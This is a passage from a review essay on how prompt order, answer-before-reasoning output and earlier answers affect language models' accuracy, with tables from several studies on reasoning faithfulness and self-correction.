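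*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to plan its effort when it had 1,024 tokens for three problems. On the hard sets, accuracy rose from 35% to 41% on the second problem and from 51% to 61% on the third. The model solved the first problem only about 10% of the time, so being first was no advantage on these sets, though the problems in each position may have differed in difficulty.

The two-problem prompts used by Rodionov and colleagues are a better test of the budget's role. The researchers allowed 80,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5 used about 40,000 on average for both problems together. Each maths problem appeared once first and once second. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost in each position, compared with solving the problems alone.

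| Model | Loss on the first problem | Loss on the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.8 | 12.8 |

In every model except Qwen3.5, most of the loss came from having two problems in the prompt rather than from their order. Scores on the first problem fell by 7 to 15 points. Qwen3.5 scored another 9 points lower on the second problem and Kimi another 6, while the differences for the other two models could easily be due to chance. On programming tasks, gpt-oss did far worse on the first task (51%) than on the second (86%), a reversal that Rodionov and colleagues don't explain.

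The first problem in these prompts is the only one in the researchers' experiments with added material after it. Its lower accuracy shows that accuracy can fall without long text before the problem. But the added material is another task for the model to solve, so this doesn't test the effect of putting the plays after the problem. The researchers also didn't count the reasoning tokens for the two problems separately.

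Neither study isolates the effect of a problem's place in the prompt, because the model normally answers the problems in the order they appear. By the time it reaches a later problem, it has written thousands of tokens about other problems, which may interfere with its reasoning. Pan and colleagues found that models did better when the easier problems came first than when the harder ones did, which suggests that earlier work affects later answers. Asking for the answers in reverse order would separate the effect of position from that of answering order. If answering order causes the drop in accuracy, the drop would then appear on the problems at the start of the prompt instead of those at the end.

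### Answers written before their reasoning

The order of the output has a clearer effect. Suppose a user asks a model to give the date a lease ends and then explain it. The model chooses the tokens of the date using only the prompt and what it has written so far, so writing the explanation can't help it produce the date, and it can't change the date afterwards. The explanation may still be accurate, because the model may have found the right clause as it processed the prompt.

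This applies only to models that start their reply immediately. If a model first reasons about the question in hidden tokens, that reasoning can affect the date even when the visible reply gives the date before the explanation.

The request for an explanation can influence the answer because it comes first. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) compared three instructions that told the model to give its final answer immediately and then add a justification, a summary or a statement of confidence. Three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters answered best when asked for a justification and worst when asked for a summary. The paper takes this as support for the view that the justification contributes more than the length of the continuation does, but neither can affect an answer the model has already written. The difference more plausibly comes from the wording of the request, perhaps because asking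 for a justification leads the model to process the question more carefully.

Researchers tested early on whether models depend on their written reasoning by placing it after the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) included prompts in this order. Worked reasoning should help in either position if it works only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, but it would have to come first if the model relies on the steps it writes. Another version of the prompts, which gave the model extra computation without reasoning in words, scored about the same as ordinary prompts, much as filler tokens did in other early tests.

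Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much worse newer models do when they give the answer before the reasoning. They wrote 1,000 problems, each with a passage of about 1,000 tokens that contained three or four hidden numbers. The model had to find the numbers and put them into a formula, such as (X + Y) × Z. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, with LLaDA, a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA starts with a blank reply of 256 tokens, predicts all of them at every step and normally fixes the ones with the highest probability first. It can therefore fix the reasoning before the answer, even when the answer comes first in the reply.

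| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA, most certain tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, forced to go left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Having to answer first lowered Qwen's score by 62 points and LLaDA's by 12. Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's smaller drop to its ability to generate difficult tokens later. When the answer came first, LLaDA finalized it after about 10 steps for a simple sum but after 63 for (X + Y) × Z.

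The last row of the table suggests that this freedom explains only part of the difference. When Yu and colleagues made LLaDA fix its tokens from left to right, it still lost only 17 points. LLaDA also scored lower than Qwen when the reasoning came first, so it had fewer points to lose. Another possible reason is that LLaDA's answer can attend to the blank positions after it, which might work a little like filler tokens.

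Training also seems to affect how much accuracy a model loses by answering first. Dream, the diffusion model that did equally well with both prompt orders in Ok and Lee's tests, lost almost half of its accuracy on school maths problems when it had to answer first. Unlike LLaDA, it was trained from the weights of a left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it inherited some dependence on order. So a model that can use a prompt in either order isn't necessarily as flexible about the order of its output.

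The loss in performance is much less consistent on questions about pictures. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked two 7-billion-parameter models for an answer and a short explanation, varying which came first. The table shows four of the comparisons, made before any further training. The first two use questions that need general knowledge. The third gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for recognising that a sentence contradicts a picture. The last averages scores on two tasks in which the model matches a caption to one of two images.

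| Task | Qwen-VL, explanation first | Qwen-VL, answer first | LLaVA, explanation first | LLaVA, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 86.2 | 87.8 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Hard questions | 80.0 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| Contradictions | 79.2 | 52.1 | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| Matching captions | 63.5 | 62.5 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

Explaining first improved Qwen-VL's results on contradictions and worsened LLaVA's, but with only 70 hard questions, these differences could be chance. On caption matching, the order barely changed Qwen-VL's overall accuracy but did change which image it chose more often. When the first image was correct, it scored 71.5% with the explanation first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second image was correct, it scored 55.5% and 82.5% respectively.

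Formatting may also account for some of the gaps, because the models broke the required answer format more often when the explanation came first. After Liang and colleagues trained the two models on examples in both orders, the gap for contradictions shrank to 1 point for Qwen-VL and 3 points for LLaVA.

The two studies probably differ because of their tasks. Solving a formula with hidden numbers takes several steps that build on each other, and a left-to-right model that answers first has to complete them all before it writes anything. Recognising what a picture shows may involve few steps that writing a sentence of explanation first could help with.

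### Whether earlier reasoning decides the answer

Reasoning written before an answer can affect the answer but doesn't necessarily do so. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing at some point, the test classes the rest of the reasoning as post hoc, meaning that the model had already settled on its conclusion. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses two stronger interventions: replacing all the reasoning with an ellipsis, or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. It finds that models often reason post hoc on the tasks it tested.

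In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Task | Accuracy without changes | Wrong answer after a changed step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

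The model followed the changed step more often on harder tasks. Only the maths problems had altered numbers and operations, so Jia and Mu also tested altered numbers on multistep arithmetic from the hard set and altered wording on the school maths. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic and 6.5% of the time on the school maths. Difficulty thus had a much larger effect than the type of change.

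On school maths, Gemma 2 usually ignored the changed step and reached the right answer without comment. It could keep writing after that step and recalculate the result from the question. Qwen2.5-7B lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the same set of problems when it had to answer before reasoning. These results are compatible because a model can need room to write out its working without depending on any one line of it.

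A line that states an answer especially influences the answer the model gives. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used 60 pieces of reasoning that didn't end with an explicit answer. Adding a line with the correct answer raised accuracy from 17% to 57%. When the same steps were followed by a line with a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 62% of the time and never gave the correct one.

Reasoning models are routinely subject to a milder form of this influence, because they state a possible answer well before they finish reasoning. In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues examined, 77% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems presented alone came after its first stated answer. Unlike an explanation written after the final answer, this later reasoning can still change that answer, but the model generates it with a possible answer already in its context.

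### How an earlier answer resists correction

In a separate experiment from the one that moved a false claim around the question, Ni tested how much an earlier answer affects later reasoning. Ni used 100 questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time, recorded the model's short reasoning and answer to each, and put them back into the conversation as the model's previous turn. The next message contained another participant's claim about which option was right. The model then had to decide whether to keep its answer, briefly give its reasons and answer again.

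When the model's first answer was wrong and the other participant named the right option, the model corrected itself 80.2% of the time if it couldn't see its earlier reply and 23.3% of the time if it could. Even when the other participant made no claim, the model reached the right answer more often when it couldn't see its earlier reply (21.4% of new attempts) than when it could (8.5%). After allowing for this difference, Ni found that seeing the earlier reply still reduced the effect of the other participant's claim by 40 points.

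Replaying the earlier reply also made the model less likely to change correct answers. When the other participant named a wrong option, the model changed 27.6% of its correct answers without the replay and 1.9% with it. When the participant also argued persuasively for the wrong option, the model changed 40.2% without the replay and 20.5% with it.

The model's reply protected right answers about as well when it was presented as another participant's solution, so the protection didn't come simply from the reply being presented as the model's own. Sentences of the same length that contained no answer gave no detectable protection, so added length and distance from the question don't explain it either. The answer without its reasoning protected about as well against a bare claim but less well against an argument.

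These results don't fit a simple recency rule, since the correction came after the old answer and was therefore closer to the new one. They also suggest that asking a model to answer and then check itself is a poor substitute for having it reason first, because the check starts from an existing answer. The evidence comes from one model with its built-in thinking switched off, and longer reasoning might make the model easier to correct. Even without it, a correction with reasons was much more effective than a bare one. When its earlier wrong answer was visible, the model accepted the right option 71.4% of the time if the other participant explained why it was right.
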